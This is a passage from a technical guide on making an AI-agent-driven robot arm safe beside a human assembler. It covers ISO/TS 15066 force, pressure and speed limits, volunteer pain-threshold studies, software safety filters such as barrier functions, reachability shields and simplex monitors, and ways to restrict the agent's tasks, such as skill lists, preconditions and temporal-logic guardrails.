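3. The spring has stored this energy. A spring under force F holds F²/(2k).
4. Setting the two energies equal gives v = F/√(mk).

ISO/TS 15066 reaches the same formula by assuming that the bodies do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before any rebound.

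The standard estimates the robot's effective mass as half its moving mass, plus its load. For the example arm with an empty gripper, that is 13 kg plus 2 kg, or 15 kg. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, quote the specification's values of 0.6 kg for the hand and 40 kg for the back. The example also uses 40 kg for the chest because, like the back, it is part of the trunk.

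- **Chest:** the reduced mass is 10.9 kg, and a 280 N limit gives a speed of 0.54 m/s.
- **Free hand:** the reduced mass is 0.58 kg, and the same limit gives 1.35 m/s.

The hand allows a higher speed even though it is three times as stiff, because it is light enough for the robot arm to push it aside.

Both speeds are relative to the body part. If the assembler walks into a stationary arm at 1.6 m/s, she exceeds the chest limit, and no limit on the robot can prevent that.

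The face needs a separate calculation because its limit is so low. A head weighs about 4.5 kg, so at the cell's reduced speed of 250 mm per second, the arm would hit the face with about 127 N, nearly twice the limit. The position limit must therefore keep the arm away from anywhere the worker's face could be, including just above the bench when she bends down for a screw. Where that is impossible, DGUV suggests adding a guard, which can be transparent.

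### The trapped hand

A hand against the tray cannot recoil, so B in the formula becomes infinite and the reduced mass rises from 0.58 kg to the robot's full 15 kg. The table shows how much this lowers the permitted speed and how a load in the gripper affects it.

| Contact and limit | Empty gripper (15 kg) | 5 kg casting (20 kg) | Full rated load (23 kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free, 280 N | 0.54 m/s | 0.48 m/s | 0.46 m/s |
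| Hand, free, 280 N | 1.35 m/s | 1.34 m/s | 1.34 m/s |
| Hand, trapped, 280 N | 0.26 m/s | 0.23 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Hand, trapped, 140 N | 0.13 m/s | 0.11 m/s | 0.11 m/s |

At 250 mm per second, the peak force on a trapped hand would be 265 N with an empty gripper and 306 N with a gripper holding a casting. The reduced speed is therefore too high when the gripper holds a casting, even under the higher limit.

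Experts disagree about which limit applies to the peak. DGUV allows a short peak up to the transient limit, as long as the lasting force stays below 140 N. Kirschner and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 defines contact as quasi-static when the body part cannot recoil and the force lasts. A robot arm that hits a trapped hand and immediately pulls back meets only the first condition. They quote guidance from TÜV Austria, a testing company, that treats a contact as transient if it lasts at most half a second and the person can then withdraw.

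That reading is dangerous if the integrator also keeps the free hand's mass of 0.6 kg in the formula. The calculated speed limit would then be 1.35 m/s, and a trapped hand would be subjected to about 1,430 N at that speed. Treating the trapped hand's mass as infinite avoids this mistake, whichever limit the integrator chooses.

The contact force limit in the list of safety functions does not solve the problem either, because it reacts in 50 ms and, in the model, the force on a trapped hand peaks after about 22 ms. That time is of a realistic order of magnitude. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, measured average times of 28 to 41 ms on volunteers' upper arms and thighs. Only a low enough speed can limit the peak. The force limit is still essential because it stops the arm from continuing to press after the peak. The assembler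 also needs a way to free herself, such as a switch that releases the arm's brakes.

The model leaves out the force the motors apply before the arm reacts, so the integrator also has to measure contact forces in the finished cell.

### Edges and pressure

A contact fails if it exceeds either the force limit or the pressure limit. Suppose the edge of a casting touches the back of the assembler's trapped hand along a strip 2 cm long and 1 mm wide, an area of 0.2 cm². A force of 100 N is well below the 140 N limit, but the average pressure is 500 N/cm², which is above the limit for any point on the hand. To stay below the 190 N/cm² limit, the force must not exceed 38 N. According to the model, the arm would have to approach no faster than about 3 cm per second.

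Zanella and colleagues suggest scaling the permitted force with the actual contact area, so that twice the area allows twice the speed. This works only up to about 0.74 cm², where a pressure of 190 N/cm² produces a force of 140 N. For larger areas, the 140 N force limit applies.

Padding helps with both the force and pressure limits. A pad with a stiffness of 25 N/mm in front of a hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm lowers the combined stiffness to a quarter of the hand's, which doubles the permitted speed. The pad also lowers the pressure by spreading the force over a larger area, provided it is thick enough not to compress completely.

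The standard's limits do not cover contact with truly sharp objects. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, studied such contact by swinging a metal wedge, a right-angled edge and a 1.6 mm sheet against pigs' feet, used as stand-ins for human hands. In 1,080 glancing impacts, the edge caused no cuts or abrasions below 0.78 J, the sheet none below 1.10 J and the wedge none below 2.68 J. Comparison with earlier tests showed that head-on impacts did damage at less than half the energy.

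The example arm with a casting carries 0.63 J of kinetic energy at 250 mm per second, so a head-on blow from a bare edge might cut the assembler. The comparison is rough, because a free hand absorbs only part of a heavy arm's energy. But the edge caused a few cuts at the gentlest settings tested, so the true threshold for cuts may be lower.

### When the agent chooses the grasp

An agent may pick up a new object, or hold a familiar casting with its edge facing forwards instead of its flat side. Either choice can change the mass, edges and contact area.

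The weight matters least of these. Going from an empty gripper to the full rated load lowers the permitted speed for a trapped hand by about a fifth, while the bare edge lowers it by about three quarters compared with a blunt casting. The safety controller cannot detect the difference between the edge and the casting. It can monitor force through the arm's joints, but it can infer pressure only if the integrator knows the shape of whatever touches the person.

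The speed limit therefore has to be low enough to be safe with the most dangerous object the agent may handle, held in the most dangerous way. If that makes the cell too slow, the integrator has to restrict the objects or enclose them in a padded gripper.

The agent's choice of posture also affects the force of a contact. Zanella and colleagues explain that the mass a person feels depends on the arm's joint angles and the direction of the blow, and can be higher or lower than the standard's estimate. A nearly straight arm pushing along its own length can feel much heavier than the same arm bent at the elbow. ISO/TS 15066 says to avoid contact in such postures, so the safety controller needs joint limits that prevent them near people.

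Even the arm's moving mass can be hard to find out. Of the four commercial arms that Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues tested, only one had reliable manufacturer data on its joint masses.

### Disputes over the limits

Most of the criticism concerns the force limits, because nobody had tested them on volunteers before they were adopted. For *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (2022), Behrens, Pliske and colleagues tested 112 people at 28 of the 29 points, leaving out the neck muscle because doctors feared nerve damage. They simulated clamping with a hand-cranked device and impacts with a pendulum, making each test gradually stronger until the volunteer reported slight pain. Han and colleagues tested free impacts on 37 men, using a rounded cylinder and a narrower wedge.

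| Body part, free impact | Standard | Behrens and colleagues | Han and colleagues, cylinder | Han and colleagues, wedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper arm | 300 N | 110 N | 272 N | 168 N |
| Thigh | 440 N | 200 N | 311 N | 255 N |
| Breastbone | 280 N | 110 N | not tested | not tested |
| Back of the hand | 280 N | 250 N | not tested | not tested |

All the measured values are below the standard's. If the limit for the breastbone were 110 N, the example arm could approach the assembler's chest at only 0.21 m/s, slower than its reduced speed. Han and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the two studies to test conditions. Behrens and colleagues strapped the body parts in place and used a contact surface only 30 mm wide.

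Comparing pain with injury probably accounts for a larger part of the gap to the standard. According to Behrens and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 is meant to prevent any contact beyond the onset of pain, but its force limits come from data on slight injuries. They also cite early findings that bruising and swelling begin at about three times the load that causes pain. For the breastbone, that would be about 330 N, so a blow at the standard's limit of 280 N would hurt but probably not bruise. The force limits for blunt impact therefore look reasonable for preventing injury, but they don't rule out pain.

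People disagree about whether contact limits should prevent pain or only injury. Pain is the more cautious measure, and none of the 112 volunteers suffered even a slight injury. But pain also depends on a person's mood, and limits based on it make robots slow. Behrens and colleagues want a wider debate about allowing slightly more severe contact. The people who work beside a robot should have a say before a factory allows contact beyond the pain limit, because the robot could hit them.

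The samples are another weakness. Han and colleagues tested only men aged 19 to 32, and Park, Han and colleagues (2019) tested 90 men in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*. Behrens and colleagues included women and found that they had lower pain thresholds in some body regions, but calculated their proposed limits for a 70% male workforce. For clamping at the breastbone, their model gives a limit of about 80 N for that workforce and about 51 N for women alone. The integrator of the example cell should use the lower value, because the person at the bench is a woman.

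Pain thresholds can also vary within a few centimetres, so 29 points represent the body only coarsely. The pressure limits may be too high as well. When Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz tests on a control group of eleven people, the Mainz values were on average almost three times as high as theirs. Eleven people are too few to confirm that the limits are too high, but the results of Park and colleagues were much closer to those of Behrens and colleagues than to the Mainz values.

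The standard doubles its limits for free impact. Behrens and colleagues found an average factor of 1.8 for blunt contact and 2.8 for narrower surfaces. The average for blunt contact supports doubling fairly well, but the individual values ranged from 1.1 to 2.7, so a single factor is too generous for some parts of the body.

DGUV, the accident insurers' association, calls the limits from the volunteer studies "promising successors" to the preliminary ones, and its *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022) now allows assessors to use the limits from DGUV's research projects. ISO is drafting a document on contact with moving machine parts in general, with energy limits and a separate category for sliding contact. Until Annex M changes, an integrator can meet the standard with the old values, but using the lower of the old and new values for each body part is safer.

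### Two arms, hands and a torso

A machine with two arms can trap a hand in mid-air between its grippers. The free-hand speed of 1.35 m/s does not apply in that case, because the second gripper keeps the hand from moving away, just as the tray would. The integrator has to use the trapped-hand speed wherever the two arms can meet.

A moving torso adds mass and speed. Suppose a 30 kg turning torso carries two 26 kg arms. Under the standard's rule, the effective mass is half the 82 kg of moving mass plus 2 kg for the gripper, or 43 kg, and the strictest speed limit for a trapped hand falls from 0.13 to 0.08 m/s. Even this may be too fast, because *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* reports that the half-mass rule can lead to excessive contact forces with heavy robots. The safety controller also has to monitor each gripper's speed relative to the floor,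 because an arm moving at 0.2 m/s relative to a turning torso may reach the assembler at 0.4 m/s.

Robotic fingers have small contact areas and many gaps that can pinch. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) found no standard that addresses the pinching and crushing hazards of multi-fingered hands. The general pressure limits still apply, but the integrator has to work out where a person's finger could get caught. A humanoid's hands also work at face height, so a position limit that kept them away from faces would exclude much of the robot's useful range. None of these speed limits controls the force of a falling humanoid.

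### When distance works better than contact limits

PFL suits light, rounded objects and jobs in which people must constantly reach into the robot's space. But because it treats contact as possible at every moment, the arm stays slow even when nobody is near. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes systems that avoid this by switching between PFL and speed and separation monitoring (SSM) depending on how far away the person is.

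The example cell's scanner already slows the arm to 250 mm per second while the assembler is at the bench. The arm needs to slow to 110 mm per second, the strictest speed for a trapped hand, only in the last 10 cm above the tray and the bins. While she is at the bench, this lowers output from about 265 castings an hour to about 245. Slowing the whole movement to 200 mm per second would lower output further, to 225, and would satisfy only the more generous limit for a trapped hand.

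These speeds are acceptable only if the castings have no exposed edges. If the same 0.2 cm² edge hit the breastbone at more than about 8 cm per second, it would exceed the pressure limit, even in a free impact. SSM is the better choice for bare castings, and for anything else that would injure someone at any useful speed. The arm could put the castings on a chute about 2 metres long that carries them to the assembler, so she never has to reach into the arm's space. If she has to take each casting straight from the gripper, the cell needs PFL, and the gripper has to cover the edges.

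## Filtering the agent's motion commands in software

The safety controller protects people by stopping the arm, and in the example cell someone has to press reset after every stop. Suppose the agent breaks a limit every ten minutes and each stop takes 20 seconds. The cell then loses 16 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and the assembler gets used to pressing reset without looking. A safety filter is software that makes such stops rare by checking each motion command from the agent and altering or blocking any that would take the arm outside the safety envelope.

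The filter sits between the agent and the joint controller and enforces slightly stricter limits than the safety controller. While the assembler is at the bench, the filter might cap the gripper's speed at 230 mm per second, so that small control errors don't push it past 250 mm per second, where the safety controller stops the arm. The filter can also use cameras to slow the arm when a hand comes near the tray, because the floor scanner can't detect hands there. If the filter crashes, the safety controller's limits still apply, so the filter can run on an ordinary computer.

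Engineers use three main designs for these filters. A control barrier function changes an unsafe command only as much as needed to make it safe, a reachability shield replaces the command with a stop prepared in advance, and a simplex arrangement switches control of the arm to a different controller.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, is a number calculated from the positions and speeds of the robot and its surroundings. It is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For avoiding collisions, h is usually the current distance minus the smallest distance allowed. The filter keeps h from becoming negative by limiting how fast it may fall:

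dh/dt ≥ −αh

The engineer chooses α, a positive number. Under this condition, h can fall quickly far from the boundary, where it is large, but cannot fall at all at the boundary, where it is zero. If h starts at zero or above and the condition holds at every moment, h never becomes negative.

Many commands satisfy this condition, and the filter picks the one nearest to the agent's command, u_agent:

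minimise (u − u_agent)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

In the example cell, the gripper is moving straight towards the assembler's hand, which is resting on the tray. The gripper is 0.20 m away and must stay at least 0.10 m away, so h is 0.10 m. Moving the gripper at speed u makes h fall at the same speed, so dh/dt is −u. With α set to 2 per second, the condition becomes u ≤ 2 × 0.10, or 0.20 m/s. If the agent commands 0.24 m/s, the filter sends 0.20 m/s. If the agent commands 0.15 m/s, the filter changes nothing. At 0.20 m/s, the gripper is 1 cm closer after a twentieth of a second, so h is 0.09 m and the limit drops to 0.18 m/s. The limit keeps falling as the gripper approaches, so the gripper slows and never reaches the boundary.

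A real filter does the same in three dimensions, with one condition for each obstacle or part of the arm. The calculation is fast. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.356 ms per step for a single condition on the gripper. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that, with five conditions on the gripper, wrist and forearm, a laptop processor solved 99% of steps within 2.2 ms.

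The value of α matters because an arm cannot change its speed instantly. With α at 20, the filter in the example would not reduce the agent's commanded speed of 0.24 m/s until the gripper was 1.2 cm from the boundary. The arm would then have to brake at 4.8 m/s², nearly twice its maximum of 2.5 m/s².

If the assembler moves her hand towards the gripper at 0.4 m/s, the condition requires the gripper to back away at 0.2 m/s. If she reaches at 1.6 m/s, the gripper would have to back away at 1.4 m/s, which is far above the reduced speed limit. No permitted command then satisfies the condition, so every filter of this kind needs a rule for what to do when the optimisation has no solution.

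The function h can also describe something other than distance. *ContactRL* (2025) uses a barrier on the gripper's kinetic energy, ½mv², to limit how hard a learned controller may touch a person. The paper treats this as an implicit cap on contact force, but the force also depends on what the arm hits. In the example cell, the 0.63 J blow that puts about 306 N on a trapped hand would put only 177 N on a trapped chest, because the chest is softer.

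### The UR10e study

The standard SSM formula assumes that a person is always walking towards the arm. Parma and colleagues replaced that assumption with a prediction from the person's measured movement and tested the method on a Universal Robots UR10e industrial arm. Their barrier function is h = d_min − C, where C is 0.25 m and d_min is the smallest distance there would be between the person and the arm if the arm began a worst-case stop now, continuing at its present speed for 0.15 s and then braking at 2.5 m/s². The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant until the arm has stopped. The smallest distance can occur at the start of the stop, at the end, or at a moment in between when the gap stops shrinking, so the controller calculates which applies.

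The prediction lets the arm approach much faster. When a person is 1.0 m away, the standard formula lets the arm approach at 0.56 m/s. If that person is standing still, d_min stays above 0.25 m at any speed up to about 1.6 m/s. But if they then stepped forward at 1.6 m/s, an arm also moving at 1.6 m/s that could only brake would still be moving at more than 1 m/s when it hit them. Parma and colleagues rely on C to absorb such errors and on repeating the calculation 500 times a second. Repeating it detects the step sooner, but the arm still needs more than 0.6 s to brake.

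They compared three controllers in simulation, using the same recorded human movements and the same pick-and-place path for each:

- The baseline keeps to the path and slows down according to the standard SSM formula.
- Method I is a barrier filter that picks the acceleration nearest to the one that would keep the arm on its path. It may leave the path by any distance.
- Method II can slow the arm along the path, and can also leave the path within a "tube", a limit on how far each joint may stray. If the optimisation has no solution, the arm brakes as hard as it can.

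| | Baseline | Method I | Method II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps in 15,000 simulated seconds | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Waypoints reached | 100% | 62.91% | 92.91% |
| Mean speed factor (1 is full speed) | 0.15 | does not apply | 0.81 |
| Mean path error, simulation | cannot leave the path | 0.0384 m | 0.0142 m |
| Mean path error, real arm | cannot leave the path | 0.0232 m | 0.0113 m |

Method I completed the most laps but missed more than a third of its waypoints. An arm that misses the tray delivers nothing, so the laps should be weighted by the share of waypoints reached. This gives the equivalent of about 733 full laps for Method II and 625 for Method I. Method I also swung far enough off its path to enter the operator's workspace. That is a serious drawback beside a bench, because an arm that avoids one hand may move towards the other.

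Parma and colleagues highlight a 63% reduction in path error from Method I to Method II in simulation. On the real arm, the reduction was about 51%. It is unclear how much steadier Method II was on the real arm, because the text gives the standard deviation of its error as 0.0081 m and the figure gives 0.0341 m. The parameter table sets the width of the tube at 4.43 radians (about 250 degrees) for the first two joints and wider for the others. A tube that wide would hardly restrict the arm, so the unit may be a misprint.

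The study's evidence for a productivity gain is stronger than its evidence for safety. It doesn't report how often the simulated arm came too close to the person. In the real test, h was sometimes negative, and during some of those times the arm was still moving towards the person because the person had approached faster than the arm could reverse. Parma and colleagues suggest increasing C to allow for this, which would reduce the speed gain.

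### Reachability shields

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has developed a filter that never depends on finding a way out at the last moment. Its current version is the SARA shield, which *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes. At every control step, the shield does the following:

1. It calculates the next short piece of motion towards the agent's goal.
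2. It adds a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to a standstill along the same path.
3. It calculates all the space the arm could occupy until it has stopped, and all the space each part of the person's body could occupy in the same time. The person may move in any direction at up to 1.6 m/s.
4. If the two spaces do not overlap, the arm carries out the next piece of motion, and the shield keeps the new braking manoeuvre in reserve.
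5. If they do overlap, the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre that passed the check one step earlier.

The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and it takes a step only if a verified stop is available after that step. It can therefore always make a verified stop, whatever the agent commands.

In the example cell, suppose the gripper moves towards the assembler's hand at 0.25 m/s and the shield works in steps of 10 ms. The arm needs 0.1 s to brake, so it travels 1.5 cm during one step and the stop that follows. Her hand could travel 17.6 cm in that time, so the shield requires a gap of 19.1 cm. With her hand 20 cm away, it allows the step. If she then reaches forward at full speed, the gap is 18.1 cm at the next check, and the arm begins its stored stop. A camera whose measurements arrive 50 ms late would add 8 cm to the required gap.

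The SARA shield can also allow contact if the arm's kinetic energy is below an injury threshold. The threshold is much lower for clamping than for a free impact, so the shield checks whether clamping is possible. It rules out clamping if the gap between a section of the arm and the nearest surface is wider than the body part, or if every point on that section is moving away from the surface. The arm can therefore move faster in open space than it could if every contact were treated as a potential clamp.

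*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) also used SARA's energy thresholds, but to check the motions of a learned controller at work in a factory. The highest energy was 0.295 J, well below the threshold for the hand. This is reassuring about the motions analyzed, but a learned controller can produce others, whereas a shield checks each new motion before the arm carries it out.

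Braking along the planned path also suits learned agents. An agent trained on demonstrations does best in positions like those in its training data, and a filter that pushes the arm sideways moves it into unfamiliar positions. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) combined braking along the path with a reachability check and reports up to 68% better task success than with reactive methods such as control barrier functions. However, the arm cannot go around obstacles, as *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out. Waiting works well when an assembler's hand is in the way, because the assembler will move it, but if someone leaves a toolbox on the path, the arm waits until somebody removes it.

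### The simplex arrangement

A simplex arrangement has two complete controllers and a monitor that selects which one moves the robot. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems, with an older and simpler controller ready to take over. In a robot run by an AI agent, the agent is the complex controller. The simple one might be a short program that moves the gripper back over the nearest bin at 100 mm per second, along a path the integrator has tested.

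In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor switches to the trusted controller if the agent's commands may lead to unsafe behaviour, and switches back once the system is safe and stable. The thresholds for these two switches need a clear gap between them. If the trusted controller took over when a person's hand was 0.4 m away and returned control at 0.41 m, control would switch back and forth and the arm would jerk.

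Deciding how late the monitor may switch is harder. A trusted controller works only from certain states, which control engineers call its region of attraction, and the monitor has to switch before the robot leaves that region. If the agent has wedged a casting under the rim of the tray, for example, pulling the gripper straight back would drag the tray off the bench. The trusted controller has to take over before the casting is under the rim, or open the gripper before pulling back.

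Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, compare the drawbacks of the two approaches. Filters that solve an optimisation at each step can cause chattering (rapid switching between corrections). Simplex restricts the agent more than necessary if the engineer can verify only a small region of attraction. They propose keeping several trusted controllers and calculating during operation which of them can recover the robot from its current state. On a mobile robot, this kept the system safe when they injected faults and also protected a controller that had learned by imitation.

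Simplex is still mostly a proposal for agents based on large pretrained models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) sets out a research agenda in which the monitor's thresholds come from testing and its constraints from formal verification. In a cell with a fixed arm, the simplest trusted controller brakes, which makes the arrangement much like a reachability shield. A separate program that retreats or puts down the load is worth the effort when a stopped arm would be in the way or would leave someone holding the other end of a part.

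### Tests on vision-language-action models

Since late 2025, several groups have added barrier filters to VLAs and measured both collisions and task success. Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm does household tasks with an obstacle close to the target or in the arm's path. They ran 1,600 trials with π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Agarwal added moving obstacles to the benchmark, as did *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Huang and colleagues used a real arm, with an obstacle blocking the direct route in every run.

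| Test | Collisions without and with filter | Task success without and with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, still obstacles | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles | 76% → 27% | 69% → 69% |
| Agarwal, still and moving obstacles | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Agarwal, real arm, 16 runs each | 11 runs → 3 runs | 13 runs → 11 runs |
| Huang and colleagues, real arm, usual training | 100% → 0% | 30% → 5% |
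| Huang and colleagues, real arm, varied training | 20% → 0% | not reported → 65% |

The tests used different obstacles and definitions of a collision, so the rows cannot be used to rank the filters. The figures from Park and colleagues are averages over their four groups of tasks. The figures from Huang and colleagues are for π0.5 putting a sponge into a basket.

Filtering improved the agent's performance in one test but severely reduced it in another. In Hu and colleagues' simulations, the unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target, so avoiding collisions also made the task easier. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the filter forced the arm onto a detour that its training data did not cover, and the agent rarely managed to resume the task. Adding 150 demonstrations along curved and sideways routes, without obstacles, fixed much of the problem. Demonstrations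 of going around an obstacle worked even better, with 75% success on the sponge task and 90% on closing a drawer.

Training alone did not make the arm safe. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter from the agents trained with the extra demonstrations, only 65 to 80% of runs were free of collisions with familiar obstacles, and 35 to 50% with unfamiliar ones. Other researchers train agents by penalising unsafe actions. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested such a penalty on a simulated reaching task beside a person. Even an exhaustive search for better settings did not produce an agent that both learned the task well and needed fewer emergency manoeuvres. Good training still helps in the example cell, because an agent that rarely needs correction delivers more castings.

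The filter also has to update its obstacle positions constantly when the robot works beside a person, because an assembler's hands move all the time. Park and colleagues compared their filter with one that located the obstacle only at the start of each run. When the obstacle stayed still, the simpler filter did slightly better, with collisions in 21% of runs against 27% for theirs, helped by exact position data from the simulator. When the obstacle moved, the simpler filter made little difference, reducing collisions only from 76% to 71%.

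None of these four studies measured collisions with people. The obstacles were objects such as boxes and bottles, and a filter that reliably avoids those may still fail to avoid a person's sleeve. Even the results with no failures come from few runs. Huang and colleagues had no collisions in 240 filtered runs with familiar obstacles, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.2% per run. At 265 castings an hour, a rate of 1.2% would mean about three collisions an hour. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) reports a filter on a humanoid that a person steered by remote control. There was no wrong switch and no accidental contact in 12 attempts, but that is too few to rule out a failure rate of 20%.

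### What a guarantee depends on

Hu and colleagues claim "theoretical guarantees" for their filter, but the arm using it still collided with something in 31% of runs. The proof may still be correct, because it shows only that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right object, measured it accurately and enclosed it completely in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere used to approximate its shape). They attribute the collisions mainly to failures of those conditions. For example, the software discards the farthest 20% of the measured points as probable errors, which can remove a real part of the obstacle. The proof also doesn't cover the rest of the arm.

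#### Correct positions

A filter avoids the location its sensors report for the person. In six of 624 simulated runs, Agarwal's system identified the wrong object, and the filter protected that object instead.

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) tackled this problem for the SARA shield in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*. Their system estimates a person's joint positions from two camera images and predicts how the joints will move. It then uses conformal prediction, which measures the prediction errors on recordings kept out of the training, to draw a sphere around each predicted joint. The spheres are large enough to have contained the true position in nearly all of those recordings. A second check looks for unfamiliar images and replaces their results with earlier predictions.

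They put the probability of a dangerous failure at no more than 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just inside the range for PL d, with 99.999% confidence. This is impressive for a camera system, but they call it necessary, not sufficient, for PL d. The figure holds for people and movements like those in the test data, with one person in view who spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. The assembler is in the workspace for her whole shift, so if the risk grows in proportion to the time spent there, the bound for her is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is in the range for PL a.

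#### An accurate model of the robot

The SARA shield's proof assumes that the arm follows its planned path within a known error and that the person does not actively move into a harmful contact. A heavier load than expected can make the arm stray from its path by more than that error. In Agarwal's simulations, 14% of runs ended in a collision even when the filter received the obstacle's exact shape and motion, so perception errors cannot explain those collisions. Likely causes include the unguarded elbow and upper arm, and the filter's approximation of how the rest of the arm moves when the gripper does.

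#### A solution in time

When the optimisation has no solution, Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop, and Method II in the UR10e study brakes as hard as possible. Agarwal's filter instead passes on the agent's command unchanged. That is acceptable in an experiment about bottles, but it removes the protection when the danger is greatest, so an integrator should check whether a filter does this before buying or adapting it.

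The solution can also arrive too late. Parma and colleagues' solver missed its 2 ms deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second, and the arm then repeated its previous command. One late cycle hardly matters, since an arm at 1 m/s moves only 2 mm in that time, but the arm could move half a metre if the computer froze for half a second.

#### Hardware that does not fail

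The proofs cover the filter's mathematics but not the equipment that runs it. If a camera keeps sending the same image, the filter correctly calculates commands that avoid where the assembler's hand used to be. Parma and colleagues ran their solver in Python on a desktop processor and used an ordinary stereo camera. They write that their framework "mathematically guarantees safety", but this setup has no established failure rate or performance level.

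A filter on an ordinary computer with a consumer camera is therefore not a safety function, however good its proof. Like any other extra, it does not count in the PFHD calculation or justify smaller scanner zones. If the filter stops working, the failure may go unnoticed because the safety controller still stops the robot, so the integrator should log protective stops and investigate any sudden increase.

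## Restricting which tasks and objects the agent may handle

An arm can respect every limit on position, speed and force and still injure someone. In the example cell, it could hand the assembler a knife blade-first, or stack so many castings in the tray that one slides off onto her foot an hour later. It could carry a casting, still hot from the wash, over her bare forearm. In other cells, an agent might pour one cleaning fluid into a bottle that still contains another, or press the start button of a machine that a technician is servicing. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an arm that follows a collision-free path and then puts an electronic device in water.

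These harms depend on what the object is and what is happening around it, which a safety controller cannot detect. The integrator therefore has to restrict which tasks and objects the agent may handle, as well as how the robot may move. The options below run from strictest to loosest, and the integrator can combine them in one cell.

### A fixed list of skills

The integrator can give the agent a fixed list of skills, each a short program the integrator has written and tested. The agent chooses a skill and fills in its parameters, and ordinary code rejects any value outside the permitted range. The example cell needs only two skills: picking from a given position in bin 1, 2 or 3, and placing in a given slot of the tray.

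The list blocks everything that isn't on it. An agent with no skill for pouring or pressing buttons cannot start a machine, however someone words the request. But the list does not prevent problems within a permitted skill. If someone has left a knife in bin 2, the picking skill will pick it up. Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result, a point *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) makes about agents that write and run their own robot programs.

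Limiting the agent to a list of tested skills makes it less flexible, because the integrator has to write and test a skill for each new job, and avoiding that work is a large part of why a factory buys an agent. The list also works poorly with a VLA. The integrator can restrict the VLA's instructions to "pick a casting from bin 2", but nothing forces the target positions it outputs to match those words. A cell with a VLA has to rely more on checking what the gripper has lifted and where it opens.

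### Preconditions checked by ordinary code

A precondition must be true before a skill may run. Suppose the castings weigh between 3 and 5 kg. The arm lifts each object a few centimetres above the bin and weighs it with a force sensor in the wrist, and the code lets the arm carry the object away only if its weight is in that range. Two castings stuck together weigh at least 6 kg, so the arm puts them back. It also puts back the knife, which is too light. Other preconditions might require the right gripper, a closed guard or an empty slot in the tray.

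Such checks catch only hazards that someone has anticipated and a sensor can measure. For example, a 4 kg casting with a freshly broken edge would still pass. If weighing adds one second per casting, it also reduces output while the assembler is at the bench from about 245 castings an hour to about 229.

A precondition that protects a person is a safety function and needs a performance level. Reading "guard closed" from an ordinary input is good enough to prevent damage to a gripper, but not to protect someone's arm inside the guard. During servicing, a lock on the machine's power switch protects the technician, who holds the key, and a software check of the switch is only an additional measure.

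### Written rules turned into temporal logic

Some rules are about order, such as weighing an object before carrying it. Temporal logic is a formal language for writing such rules as statements about what must always, never or eventually be true over a sequence of steps. A program can then check a whole plan against the rules before the arm moves. The weighing rule becomes "it is always true that if the gripper holds an unweighed object, the gripper is over a bin". A plan to pick, carry, weigh and place breaks this rule at the plan's second step, carrying.

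*Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) applied temporal logic to robot agents based on language models early on. When people write the rules by hand, they have to name every place and object, which hardly works in a building where both keep changing. RoboGuard, the system that Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe, uses a language model to adapt general rules to the surroundings:

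1. The designer writes rules in plain words, such as not to harm anyone, and describes the robot's functions.
2. While it works, the robot updates a map of the regions, objects and people around it.
3. A separate language model, which never receives the user's instructions, applies each rule to the map. If a person is standing in region 4, it might write the constraint "never go to region 4".
4. An ordinary program converts the constraints into a state machine and runs the agent's plan through it, one action at a time. If the plan breaks a constraint, the robot does not carry it out.

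Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the last step never passes a plan that breaks the constraints. The proof does not cover whether the language model wrote the right constraints, which is where their failures came from. In some tests, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. The map also has to be correct. In one test on a real robot, no constraint protected people until the robot had found a person and added them to the map, so this system would not protect an assembler hidden behind a trolley.

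Each check takes one language model query and about 4,300 tokens (the word fragments such models process). Temporal logic is also poorly suited to some hazards. For example, a plan that reads "place casting on stack" gives no information about whether the stack will hold.

### A second model that judges the plan

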